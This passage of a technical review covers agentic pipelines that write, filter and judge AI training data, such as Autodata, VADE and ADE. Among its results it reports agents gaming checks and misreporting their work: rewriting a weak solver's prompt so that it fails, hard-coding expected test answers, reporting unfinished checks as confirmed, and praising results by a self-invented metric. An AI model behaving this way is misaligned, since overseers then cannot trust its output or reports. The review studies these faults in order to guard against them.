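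When the team switched off the revisions aimed at failures, the average with the annotated data fell by 7.4 points. Without pruning and truncating, it fell by 1.2 points, so these cuts improved the model slightly as well as saving training time. Without the memory bank, which holds notes the model consulted during the test, the lead over EnvScaler shrank to 2.3 points with the annotated data and 1.0 with the logs. Much of the lead therefore came from those notes rather than from better training data.

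The tests also may not have been fully separate from the search, although the team writes that the three tests played no part in it. A graph of "dev performance" shows values identical to the average test scores, and the team chose λ = 0.3 because it gave the best average on the three tests. The team also describes memory entries in the final program that the model retrieves when they match the current benchmark. The graph may just be mislabeled, but the reported scores could partly reflect use of the tests during the search.

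### Writing questions from documents

In the computer science and legal experiments of Autodata, Kulikov and colleagues gave agents source documents but no existing questions. For computer science, the agents used more than 10,000 research papers to write questions for training Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning.

A main agent sends one paper at a time to a model called the *challenger* and decides what to do with the result. The challenger reads the whole paper and writes a short description of the setting, a question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria. Some criteria add points for a specific insight, and others deduct points for a specific mistake. The challenger's instructions rule out questions of the form "explain why X works", because weak models already score about 74% on those.

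A *quality verifier*, also a language model, then reads the paper and the question. It rejects the question if the description gives away the answer, if recall is enough to answer it, or if the rubric has too few criteria or vague ones. A rejected question goes back to the challenger before any other model sees it.

Two models then attempt the question without access to the paper. The *weak solver* is Qwen3.5-4B, the target model, and the *strong solver* is Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times its size. Each makes three attempts, which a judge marks against the rubric, criterion by criterion. The weak solver goes first, and if it does too well, the software skips the strong solver to save computing time.

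The main agent accepts the question only if

- the strong solver averages at least 0.65,
- the weak solver averages below 0.5, and
- the strong solver is at least 20 points ahead.

The limit on the weak solver ensures that the target model has something left to learn. The minimum for the strong solver guards against questions that nobody could answer, for example because the rubric is wrong. The required gap excludes fewer additional questions than it might seem to, because any pair of scores that meets the other two conditions already differs by more than 15 points.

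Kulikov and colleagues give two versions of this rule. In the main agent's instructions, the weak solver may average up to 0.65 and the strong solver needs only 0.60. It is unclear which version produced the published data.

### One question through two rounds

An invented example is a paper about caches, which are small, fast stores for files that users often request. A full cache usually discards the file that has gone unused for longest. The paper proposes a cache that predicts the next requests, and shows that this cache usually works better.

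In the first round, the challenger writes a question about why prediction works better than the usual rule. The 4B model gives a sensible general answer each time and scores 0.70, 0.76 and 0.73. Its average of 0.73 is far above the limit, so the strong solver doesn't run. The main agent records the question as too easy, along with its score, and prompts the challenger for an entirely new question from a different angle.

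The challenger rereads the paper and finds that the predictor retrains every night on the day's requests. Its new question is which cache will do better, and why, on a morning when a news event sends users to files that nobody has opened before. The rubric awards points for noticing that the predictor still relies on yesterday's requests while the usual rule adjusts with every new request, and deducts points for claiming that the predictor adapts at once.

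The 4B model scores 0.38, 0.47 and 0.44, an average of 0.43, and the software then calls the strong solver, which scores 0.71, 0.80 and 0.74, an average of 0.75. The main agent accepts the question because the strong solver's average meets the minimum and is 32 points higher than the 4B model's. If the strong solver had averaged 0.60, the agent would have listed the question as one that the strong solver failed and asked for another.

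### Results on computer science

Accepted questions took an average of 6.59 rounds. Of the failed rounds the team analyzed, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver could not answer it reliably. The challenger usually began with a broad question about the paper's main idea, as in the example, and moved to particular steps or trade-offs after feedback.

The loop discarded most of its material. It produced an acceptable question for about 2,800 papers, and a final pass of the quality verifier cut these to 1,300. It is a little surprising that more than half failed this pass, since the verifier had already checked questions inside the loop.

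For comparison, the team had the same model write questions in a single attempt, with step-by-step reasoning but without solvers or feedback. They applied the quality verifier to these too and kept 1,300. The 4B model averaged 0.677 on these questions and the 397B model averaged 0.696, so the questions barely distinguished a small model from a very large one. On the accepted questions from the loop, the 4B model averaged 0.458 and the 397B model averaged 0.772.

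The team then trained one copy of the 4B model on each dataset and tested both copies on 100 held-out questions of each kind. The scores are averages over three attempts.

| Training data for the 4B model | Questions written without the loop | Questions written with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| 1,300 written without the loop | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| 1,300 written with the loop | 0.774 | 0.632 |

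The model trained on the loop's data scored higher on both tests. Its lead of 0.047 on the easier questions is the stronger evidence for the loop, because the other model had trained on exactly that kind of question. Its lead of 0.132 on the harder questions comes partly from having trained on that kind itself.

However, a single model, Kimi-K2.6, directed the loop, wrote the questions and rubrics, judged the solvers' attempts, gave the reward during training and graded the final test. Kimi's reward also trained the comparison model, so a general tendency to write answers that Kimi scores highly would have raised both models' scores. But the loop keeps questions on which Kimi gives the two solvers different marks, and half of the test questions come from the same procedure. If Kimi misreads a paper, the mistake can pass unnoticed into the reference answer, the rubric, the reward and the test.

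The experiment therefore shows that the model became better at answering Kimi's questions, as judged by Kimi. It does not show whether computer scientists would agree with the rubrics, or whether the model would do better on questions from another source. Kulikov and colleagues also found that some questions depended too much on particular experimental figures in a paper and did not test more generally useful reasoning.

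In some runs, the agents also tried to cheat by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. This creates a large gap between the solvers without improving the question. The team responded by restricting what the agents could do.

### Legal questions and the opposite fault

The legal experiment started from court opinions and other public legal documents, and used the same models in the same roles. This time the single-attempt questions were much too hard. The 4B model averaged 0.159 on them, and on many questions at least four of its five attempts scored zero.

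Such questions are nearly useless for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method the team used. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If five answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, and training makes answers like the last one more likely and answers like the first one less likely. If all five score zero, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

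The rule from the computer science experiment would not have caught this problem. The strong solver averaged 0.717 on the legal questions, 56 points ahead of the weak solver, so most of the questions would have passed immediately. Adding a minimum score for the weak solver would help, but it would not show why the weak solver had failed. A question may require an obscure statute that the weak solver has never learned, in which case practice will not help, or reasoning that it sometimes gets right.

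Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge, again Kimi, which reads every attempt's score on every criterion. It has to describe what the weak and strong attempts achieved, explain the difference, rate the question's suitability for GRPO, and either accept the question or suggest an improvement. For example, it might report that every weak attempt recites the same general rule, and suggest a question in which the client's situation makes the rule hard to apply. Under its instructions, doubtful cases go to another round, and a more lenient rubric does not count as an improvement. A few fixed rules remained, such as a 1,000-character limit on the question.

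After an average of five rounds, the score of the weak solver, the 4B model, on accepted questions rose to 0.283, while the strong solver's stayed at about 0.70. The gap narrowed from 56 to 42 points, whereas in computer science the loop had widened it. The standard deviation of the weak solver's scores across attempts at the same question also rose, from 7.9 to 12.6 points, which gives GRPO larger differences between attempts to compare.

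The team trained on 2,800 questions of each kind and tested the models on PRBench-Legal, an existing benchmark of 500 legal questions with rubrics written by experts. Both Kimi and GPT-5 graded the answers.

| Model | Graded by GPT-5 | Graded by Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no further training | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| 4B, questions written without the loop | 0.377 | 0.343 |
| 4B, questions written with the loop | 0.441 | 0.393 |
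| 397B, no further training | 0.404 | 0.358 |

This is much better evidence than the computer science results because the test questions and one of the two graders came from outside the loop. The small model also outperformed the strong solver that had helped select its training data.

Some of the gain may still come from the form of the questions. The judge's instructions name PRBench-Legal as the target and describe its questions as messy and full of competing issues. The loop also shortened the average question from 1,569 to 900 characters, closer to the length of the benchmark's prompts. Kulikov and colleagues call this incidental, but it is to be expected given the 1,000-character limit.

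### Problems with a single correct answer

Another experiment used mathematics and physics problems with a single short answer, so that grading depends less on the judge's opinion. The main agent accepted a problem if the 4B model solved it at most once in four attempts and the 397B model solved it at least three times. The team compared 9,000 accepted problems with 9,000 from the Principia collection, an existing set of model-written problems that also served as examples for the agent.

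The gains were far smaller on the separate Principia benchmark, which was built from problems that people had selected. The untrained 4B model solved 50.4% of them. Training on the existing problems raised this to 51.1%, and training on the new ones raised it to 51.5%. Training on both sets gave 51.2%, so doubling the data did not help.

Part of the improvement came from shorter answers. The 4B model had often reached its limit of 65,536 tokens before it finished, and learning to finish in time is useful but different from learning more mathematics. After training on the new data, the model corrected 945 of its answers to held-out problems from the loop, and in 55% of these cases its earlier attempt had run out of tokens.

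### Improving the agent's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also automated the design of the agent. A second system tried to improve a collection of prompts for the computer science loop. It picked a prompt, ran the loop on a batch of papers, and had Kimi read the trajectories and explain why questions had failed. A coding agent, also running on Kimi, then changed the prompt. The system added the new version to the collection only if more of its questions met the acceptance rule on 25 validation papers.

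The system picked each new starting prompt with a probability proportional to exp(s/0.1), where s is the prompt's pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 80% was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with 70%, but weaker prompts could still be picked.

Over 233 attempts, the pass rate rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The system added a rule to the instructions that a question is too easy if a model can answer it without reading the paper. It banned descriptions that mention the paper's solution. It also removed all criteria that deduct points, because they often misfired and lowered the strong solver's score. Finally, it enforced a consistent format for the rubric's weights, since entries such as "+8" instead of 8 had been causing errors.

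The paper's abstract describes this as an even larger performance gain, but only the pass rate improved. Kulikov and colleagues do not report training a model on the improved agent's questions. The 79.6% score was also measured on the same validation papers used to select the prompts. Requiring questions to depend on the particular paper could easily worsen the problem they had noticed earlier of questions tied to one paper's figures.

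### How well agents write training tasks on their own

The Autodata software makes the agent test every question on the target model. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they have to organize this work themselves. The tasks are also more complicated, each consisting of instructions, a working software environment and a program that checks the result.

The agent receives an existing task and records of six attempts at it by the target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has 45 minutes to write one new task that tests the same weaknesses. It may search the web and run drafts on the target model, but may not call any other model. The team used 24 original tasks, eight from each of three collections covering software and terminal work, scientific computing and office workflows.

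Before the agent starts, Claude Opus 5 turns the six records into a hidden rubric with an average of five behaviors. One such behavior is settling a conflict between two documents by their dates, without reading which of them overrules the other. After delivery, the target model attempts the new task six times, and Claude Opus 5 checks the records to see which of the behaviors the task brought out. The score for a task is a product:

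score = gate × difficulty × quality

The *gate* is 0 if the task has a disqualifying defect, such as a checking program that accepts wrong answers or a plot copied from the original with new names. Otherwise it is 1. *Difficulty* is 1 if the target model solves the task one to four times out of six, and 0 otherwise. *Quality* depends on how many of the behaviors in the hidden rubric the task brings out, with full marks for 60% of them, rounded up to a whole number. If the rubric has five behaviors, a task that brings out three gets 1, and one that brings out two gets 0.67.

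| Agent | Suitable difficulty | No defects, among those | Quality of usable tasks | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

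No agent scored above 0.2, mainly because at least three quarters of each agent's tasks were too easy or too hard for the target model. Tasks of the right difficulty usually covered the rubric well. The agents could identify what the target model was bad at, but they had trouble writing tasks that the model would solve only some of the time.

The trajectories show several ways this went wrong. Agents spent most of the session reading the records and left the difficulty test for the last few minutes. They ran a draft once, made a large change in response and delivered the new version without testing it. Some added a subtle condition that should have made the task harder, then explained it in the instructions to be fair, so the target model had nothing left to work out.

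Staying close to the original task makes it easy to get the difficulty right, but it raises the risk of disqualification. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, had the most tasks in the right difficulty range, with 12, but seven of them had defects, and it finished last.

Kimi K3 wrote a better version of an office task that the target model had solved six times out of six. The original task was to find one customer's email and post a summary to a chat channel. In the new version, the model must read a night's worth of alerts and report only the critical incidents that were not closed in a later email. The tools and setting are the same, but the target model solved this version only twice.

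The ranking of the agents is not very reliable. Each agent delivered 48 tasks, of which five to ten were usable, and the order changed completely from one collection to the next. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest on terminal work and zero on office workflows. The difficulty measure is also rough, since a target model that solves a task 10% of the time in the long run has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on any of the tasks, so they measured whether a task would pass inspection, not how much a model would learn from it.

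With more time (180 minutes per task), Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and none of its tasks in the right range had defects. The team also raised the model's reasoning effort in this run, so the extra time may not account for all of the improvement. The cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62, because the agent spent about three times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks. These costs exclude the target model's own attempts, which an agent has to run whenever it checks the difficulty of a draft.

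## Judging a single example

Agents that collect, write or rewrite examples produce many faulty ones, so a developer needs a way to accept or reject each example before training. When a language model makes this decision, its mistakes depend on the kind of test it applies and on what it can read besides the example.

### Kinds of test

The simplest judge gives each example one score, and the software keeps every example above a threshold, as with the grades behind FineWeb-Edu. The score can also be a yes or no. When there is no reference answer, *VerifyBench* (2025) gives the judge a mathematics problem and a solution, tells it to analyze both, and asks for a yes or no on the last line. A single score takes little compute and can reflect almost any visible fault, but it does not identify the fault. It is also unstable. According to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*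 (2026), a judge may rate the same response differently depending on which other examples it has seen.

A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one. This requires no threshold, but one answer wins even when both are bad. The verdict can also change with the order in which the judge reads the answers, according to earlier work cited in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026).

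A rubric, such as the one Autodata's judge uses, divides the judgment into criteria and shows where an answer failed, but it covers only the faults its author anticipated. A judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether the example agrees with an answer the developer already trusts. This works well for a date or a number. But if the reference is wrong, the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

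Running a program is the most dependable way to check the behavior its tests cover. A test can confirm that the program sorts a list, however persuasive or confused its comments are. Passing the tests doesn't show that they cover the whole task, or that the program isn't simply recognizing the test inputs.

Code can check parts of a written analysis too. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which agents write tasks from company filings, court documents and other professional sources. Its software searches the source documents for every quotation. About 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the sources. The search does not show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim attached to it, so a model has to judge that separately.

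### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 examples are faulty, and that a judge rejects 90% of the faulty examples and 10% of the sound ones. It rejects 900 of the 1,000 faulty examples and 900 of the 9,000 sound ones, so half of what it discards is sound. The training set then contains 8,100 sound examples and 100 faulty ones, a fault rate of 1.2%.

The same judge gives very different results on other pools of 10,000 examples.

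| Faulty share of the pool | Sound, kept | Faulty, kept | Faulty share of kept | Discarded | Sound share of discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% | 5,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 8,100 | 100 | 1.2% | 1,800 | 50% |
| 1% | 8,910 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,080 | 92% |

When only 1% of the pool is faulty, the judge removes 90 faulty examples and 990 sound ones, or eleven sound for every faulty one. This may still be worthwhile if new examples are easy to get and a single fault does a lot of harm. But a judge is more likely to reject sound examples that are unusual or difficult, so the loss can be worse than losing 990 sound examples at random.

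Developers rarely know how often their judge is wrong. Chen and colleagues measured this for VADE's judge by having two people, one with a background in finance and one in law, regrade 60 answers using the same information the judge had. The people and the judge agreed on 96.7% of individual rubric items. But an answer passes only if every item does, so a disagreement on one item can change the result for the whole answer. The people failed 6 of the 30 answers that the judge had passed, and passed 5 of the 30 that it had failed.

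If a model's answers pass on 200 of 1,000 tasks and a filter keeps only those, then at these rates about 40 of the 200 kept answers would fail a human review, and about 133 of the 800 discarded ones would pass it. The rates come from only 30 answers in each group, so the true rates could be quite different.

### The source and the reference answer

A judge that has not read a document cannot detect that an answer contradicts it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of prices per square foot, but it answered that the passages did not establish the cost. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. The same judge flagged the answer when it could also read the passages.

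Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho then changed only what the judge could read. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against sources, they measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty examples the judge rejects and the share of sound examples it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5, and the judge in the arithmetic above scores 0.9. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Some judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source.

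A filter built on these judges would be much weaker than the one in the example. If each judge were wrong equally often on sound and faulty examples, the best judge without the source would lower the faulty share of a pool from 10% to 7.3%, but would discard 41% of the sound examples. The worst judge with the source would lower the faulty share to 3.1% and discard 22.5% of the sound examples.

The judge found 98% as many errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source as it did with the whole source. Adding ten irrelevant documents made it miss more errors.

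Showing the judge a reference answer is less certain to help. The case for it is strongest when only one answer is right. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets. Their average accuracy was 79.1% with a strong reference and the best prompt, compared with 72.3% and 71.2% for two prompts without a reference. Two other methods that used references reached only 74.8% and 74.0%, so how the judge uses the reference also seems to matter. Weaker judges gained more, presumably because they are less likely to have the right answer without it.

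A judge without a reference can answer the question itself and compare the given answer with its own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improves judgments when the judge's answer is right but worsens them when it is wrong, because the judge then penalizes correct answers. A trusted reference avoids this problem only if the judge follows it, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes judges that rely on their own knowledge instead.

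The case for hiding the reference from the judge is strongest when many answers are acceptable. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a reference helped on questions with a single answer, but a correct reference summary did not help on news summaries. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference summary alone and 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article. When the judge had the article, adding the reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge probably mistook harmless differences from the reference for errors.

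A reference can also make its own mistakes harder to notice. Chen and colleagues collected 133 defects in VADE's reference answers, all found when another agent worked out the answer from the evidence without seeing the reference. They gave the defective versions to an inspector model, which could read both the reference and the evidence, and then to a second inspector, which also had the first one's report. Together the inspectors found 57% of the defects, missed 32% entirely, and in the remaining cases raised a concern about the right item but described the wrong problem. Of the 28 defects in which the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, they missed 16, since nothing in the reference looked wrong on its own. The experiment favors hiding the reference because it includes only defects found that way, and inspectors may well catch others that this method misses.

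Developers can use references at some stages of the process and withhold them at others. VADE's finance judge reads the answer and the record of the searches behind it, writes preliminary findings, and only then receives the reference and the rubric. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a validator that decides whether a proposed error in a mathematical solution is serious. References help to find and screen the errors in its training examples, but the validator works without them.

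An uninformed judge does further damage when an agent rewrites examples based on its comments. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks with explicit constraints, such as a required length. First drafts met 84% of the constraints. Revisions met 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the failures. A judge that had seen the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm as one that had seen neither.

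### The outcome of a trajectory

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that calculates refunds. It makes the program return the exact figure the test expects, and the test passes. A filter that checks only outcomes keeps this trajectory, and the target model learns to hard-code expected answers. Another agent finds and corrects the real error and checks several cases, but the test server loses its connection before the test finishes. The filter discards this trajectory, although it is the better example.

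The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose half of 1,000 trajectories use a sound method and half an unsound one. If sound methods succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the filter keeps 400 sound and 100 unsound trajectories. On harder tasks, the success rates might be 10% and 5%. The filter then discards 450 sound trajectories and keeps 50 sound and 25 unsound ones, so a third of the training data comes from trajectories with an unsound method.

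There is still a good case for filtering on outcomes. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses an expert model's trajectories only when the final answer is correct. It argues that trajectories with wrong answers add noise and contradict the reward, which also depends on the outcome. It also argues that the model being trained can learn from its own failed attempts. An outcome is also much easier to check than a chain of decisions.

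In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judged both the outcome and the steps of more than 16,000 attempts by 21 models at tasks such as planning a trip or diagnosing a server fault. A judge scores each step on how well the agent keeps to the goal, avoids wasted effort, uses the information it has and verifies its results. The goal score is multiplied by a weighted sum of the other three, so an irrelevant step scores zero however well the agent carries it out. Good steps and good outcomes were only moderately correlated (0.466). Requiring both removed what the paper calls lucky passes, attempts that succeeded despite poor steps, which made up 21.2%, apparently of the successful attempts.

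They also used the judge to select training data from about 20,000 trajectories. With three attempts per task, models trained on the selected trajectories had pass rates 10 to 19 points higher than models trained on a random sample. But the selected trajectories also had to reach a correct outcome, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of judging the steps.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested the two kinds of filter separately. They recorded strong agents training small models and used these trajectories to teach another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do the same. A behavior filter removed trajectories in which, for example, the agent kept changing its training recipe without studying any errors, or never submitted a model in the right format. An outcome filter removed trajectories in which the small model did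 not improve. The scores run from 0, for no improvement in a small model, to 100, for matching its developer's own fine-tuned version.

| Trajectories used for training | Average over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Filtered by outcome | 26.1 |
| Filtered by behavior | 30.7 |
| Filtered by both | 53.3 |

Twelve tasks is a small sample, and more than half of the lead over the behavior filter came from a single function-calling benchmark. Still, the gap is large and suggests that each filter removes faults the other lets through.

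The outcome filter also had a drawback. Gao and colleagues had included many difficult mathematics tasks, but the recorded agents rarely improved a model on them, so few trajectories from these tasks passed the filter. They attribute the trained model's score of zero in competition mathematics to this. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained on trajectories filtered only by behavior also scored zero.

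*RSI-Prime* (2026) sets a higher bar for similar trajectories. Each one must pass four judges, and the submitted model must satisfy

g = (s_post − s_base) / (s_instruct − s_base) > 0.5

where s_post is its score, s_base is the score before training and s_instruct is the score of the official fine-tuned version. If these last two are 20 and 60, the agent has to reach more than 40. The trajectories that pass still contain failed attempts along the way.

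Failed attempts within a successful trajectory are often worth keeping. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that selecting successful trajectories can remove the failed installations and dead ends that would teach a model to diagnose problems. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) allows tool-use errors as long as the agent recovers and reaches a verified result. This keeps examples of recovery but still discards sound attempts that fail at the very end.

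### The author's stated reasoning

An agent usually explains what it is doing, and a judge may need the explanation to tell a deliberate step from a lucky guess. The judge needs to read the explanation if it will be part of the training data. Chen and colleagues train models to imitate the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so bad reasoning is a fault in the example. But Gao and colleagues leave the reasoning summaries out of their training examples.

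The reason to hide the explanation, or at least distrust it, is that agents claim to have done things they have not. When Chen and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, redo 81 steps of VADE's work on one task, it reported unfinished or unprovable checks as confirmed at eight steps, compared with two in the original run. In one case, the smaller model reported that a document's text matched exactly after reading only about 20,000 of its 25,000 characters.

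An agent can also misjudge its work by relying on a poor measure it made up itself. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to merge three-dimensional scans of a scene taken from several angles. The agent invented a quality measure that rewarded points near the first scan, scored about 0.90 on it, called the results excellent and stopped after 12 minutes. It scored 48 out of 100 on the hidden test. Another model, which questioned what a similar measure was rewarding, scored 78.

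These cases show that an agent's account of its work can be wrong, but not how often a judge accepts a wrong account. To measure that, someone would have to give a judge the same actions and results with and without the agent's account.

### The author's identity and other verdicts

Knowing which model wrote an example could help a judge look for that model's usual faults. It could also bias the judge, since judges may favor text from their own model family. Chen and colleagues had three models sort task defects into types without telling them where the tasks came from. The models agreed closely, with pairwise kappas of 0.90 to 0.95. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not repeat the sorting with the origin visible, so the effect of hiding it is unclear. A judge may also recognize a model's style even when the model's name is hidden.

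The developer can make better use of the author's identity than the judge can. In the filter example, a rejected example has a 50% chance of being faulty if 10% of its author's examples are faulty, but only about an 8% chance if 1% are. A developer who knows which model wrote each example can send a reliable model's rejected examples to a second review and discard an unreliable model's, without telling the judge who wrote them.

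Verdicts from several judges are most useful when no judge has seen the others' verdicts. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. From the pool with 1,000 faulty examples, the majority would let through about nine, compared with 100 for a single judge. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses this kind of vote, and counts a proposed error as serious only if at least three of five votes agree. But the errors of real judges are not independent. Five runs of one model may share a misunderstanding, and a judge that reads an earlier verdict may be swayed by it, much as its scores shift with the examples it has seen.

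When two judges disagree, showing their verdicts to a third can help. VADE's two main judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade separately. If their verdicts differ, a third judge reads both sets of findings and decides, which lets it concentrate on the disputed items. Such disputes may be common in some languages. An earlier study cited in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* had five judges evaluate text in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3, with even less agreement in languages with little training data.

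### How VADE checks its tasks

VADE combines many of these checks and writes the answer before the question. An agent first looks for an analysis that the sources can support, and links each part to exact quotations. Another agent reopens the sources, looks for omissions and writes the reference answer, including every calculation. Software checks the quotations and the arithmetic.

A separate agent, the *reproducer*, then works out each required result from the quotations without seeing the reference. A third agent compares the two analyses item by item. It rechecks the evidence even when they agree, because both may rest on the same mistake. If they differ, it decides whether the reference needs repair or the reproducer made an error.

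An agent writes the question only after this, along with a *scoring contract*, a rubric that lists the required results, acceptable alternatives and errors that fail an answer outright. Two reviewers check the finished task, and a last pass corrects the wording. The system gives each role only what it needs.

| Role | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Reproducer | The objective and the quotations |
| Validity reviewer | The question and public sources |
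| Consistency reviewer | The question, reference, contract and source files |
| Model that attempts the task | The question and the permitted tools |
| Judge of the attempt | The question, quotations and attempt, then the reference and contract |

The validity reviewer is there partly because the reproducer can miss the same things as the reference. In one trial where agents wrote the question first, a banking task passed the reproduction, but a primary source outside the selected quotations supported a different answer, which the rubric would have failed.

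The checks found that at least 76.7% of the 1,000 finished finance tasks had needed repair, most often because the question and the contract did not match. The reproduction exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. Two people with finance backgrounds reviewed 186 finished tasks and found substantive problems in 12, nine of which concerned the fairness of the scoring. A typical task used 24.4 million tokens, which is a lot of compute for one example.

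To see what VADE's process added, Chen and colleagues gave the same model the sources of 50 finished tasks and had it write a task from each set of sources in a single session. The reference answers had defects in 16 of the directly written tasks and in 4 of the finished ones. The comparison favored VADE's tasks because they had already passed similar checks.

The quality of the result also depends on the models that check it. In the replay with Qwen3.8-27B, 27 of the 81 outputs were usable without changes, compared with 57 in the original run. The smaller model did well on narrow steps but tended to explain away conflicts. For example, one report's cover was dated June 15, but the file's metadata showed that it became public on June 16. The model attributed the difference to an upload delay without evidence and let the task pass.

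VADE's contracts are strict about unsupported claims. One task asks whether a 33% rise in the money that SouthState, a bank, sets aside for bad loans means that its loans have become riskier. The rise does not show this, because the bank's lending grew by 39% over the same period, largely through acquisitions. All six models that attempted the task reached the right conclusion, so a judge that looked only at the conclusion would have accepted every answer. All six failed under the contract. Three attributed the rise to the acquisitions, which the sources do not establish, and the others made errors in supporting figures or were less precise than required.

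Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on successful trajectories from 400 finance tasks. Its pass rate rose from 6.7% to 21.3% on 75 held-out tasks and from 29.6% to 51.9% on the public questions of Finance Agent Benchmark v2, an outside test. Because the training data included only successful trajectories, the experiment does not separate the effect of the strict filter from the effect of practice on the tasks.

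## Judging whether a change to the data helped

After a training run, a curating agent has to decide from a new score and a large set of records whether its last change to the data helped and why, because its next experiment depends on the answer. An agent that predicted an improvement may read the records too favorably. Ding and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tried to prevent this with Agentic Data Engineering (ADE), a system that divides the work among several agents and withholds the prediction from the agent that analyzes the results.

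### The roles

ADE works through a series of *plans*, each of which tests one idea with one training run. The *Coordinator* writes each plan and can use it to start a new direction or to revisit, challenge or combine earlier plans. It has to state a hypothesis, explain how the change should work, and list the results it expects and those that would count against the idea. It also specifies whether each of two scores must rise or just not fall. The harness then freezes the plan.

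The *Builder* turns the plan into a script. It can try the script on the data and revise it up to twice, but it cannot train the target model to see which version scores better. Testing a different hypothesis requires a new plan. After the Builder finishes, ordinary software, which Ding and colleagues call the Engine, trains and tests the model and collects the records.

The *Analyzer* first looks through the records and writes criteria for a closer review. A smaller model, the *Review Worker*, then applies these criteria to individual records. In the fine-tuning tasks, it reviews every selected example and every answer on the in-loop test. The Analyzer sees the judgments only after it has finalized the criteria, so it cannot adjust the criteria to suit the outcome. It then writes its findings, with links to the records, and includes possible alternative explanations.

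No agent compares the findings with the prediction until this point, when the *Plan Summarizer* judges whether the hypothesis held up. The *Run Summarizer* adds the result to a memory that the Coordinator reads before making its next plan.

| Role | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Shared memory, the list and ranking of plans, the remaining budget |
| Builder | The plan, its earlier findings, approved earlier scripts, the candidate data |
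| Analyzer | The script, selected examples, training measurements, the model's answers and in-loop score |
| Review Worker | Individual records and the Analyzer's criteria |
| Plan Summarizer | The plan, its earlier findings, the analysis and the measured results |
| Run Summarizer | The shared memory, one plan's new findings, the list and ranking of plans |

The Analyzer receives the new model's score, but not the plan, any memory of earlier work, or the earlier score that the plan was supposed to beat. None of the agents receives held-out results.

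### Reading results without the prediction

Suppose the plan is to replace long worked solutions with short ones, and the prediction is that the target model will waste fewer tokens and finish more problems. After training, the model's answers are shorter and it solves one more problem out of 30, but it also stops early on several hard problems without solving them. An analyst who knows the prediction can easily conclude from the first two results that the plan worked.

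An analyst that sees only the records has no conclusion to defend. It might notice that the model solved the extra problem in only one of 32 attempts, or that the short solutions contained more algebra than the ones they replaced. The added algebra could explain the gain as well as the shorter length could.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked them whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They also assigned each agent a short statement of belief for or against immigration. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical, slightly negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them.

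Over many runs, the average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes. The bias was also hard to detect afterwards. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses across this question and three others.

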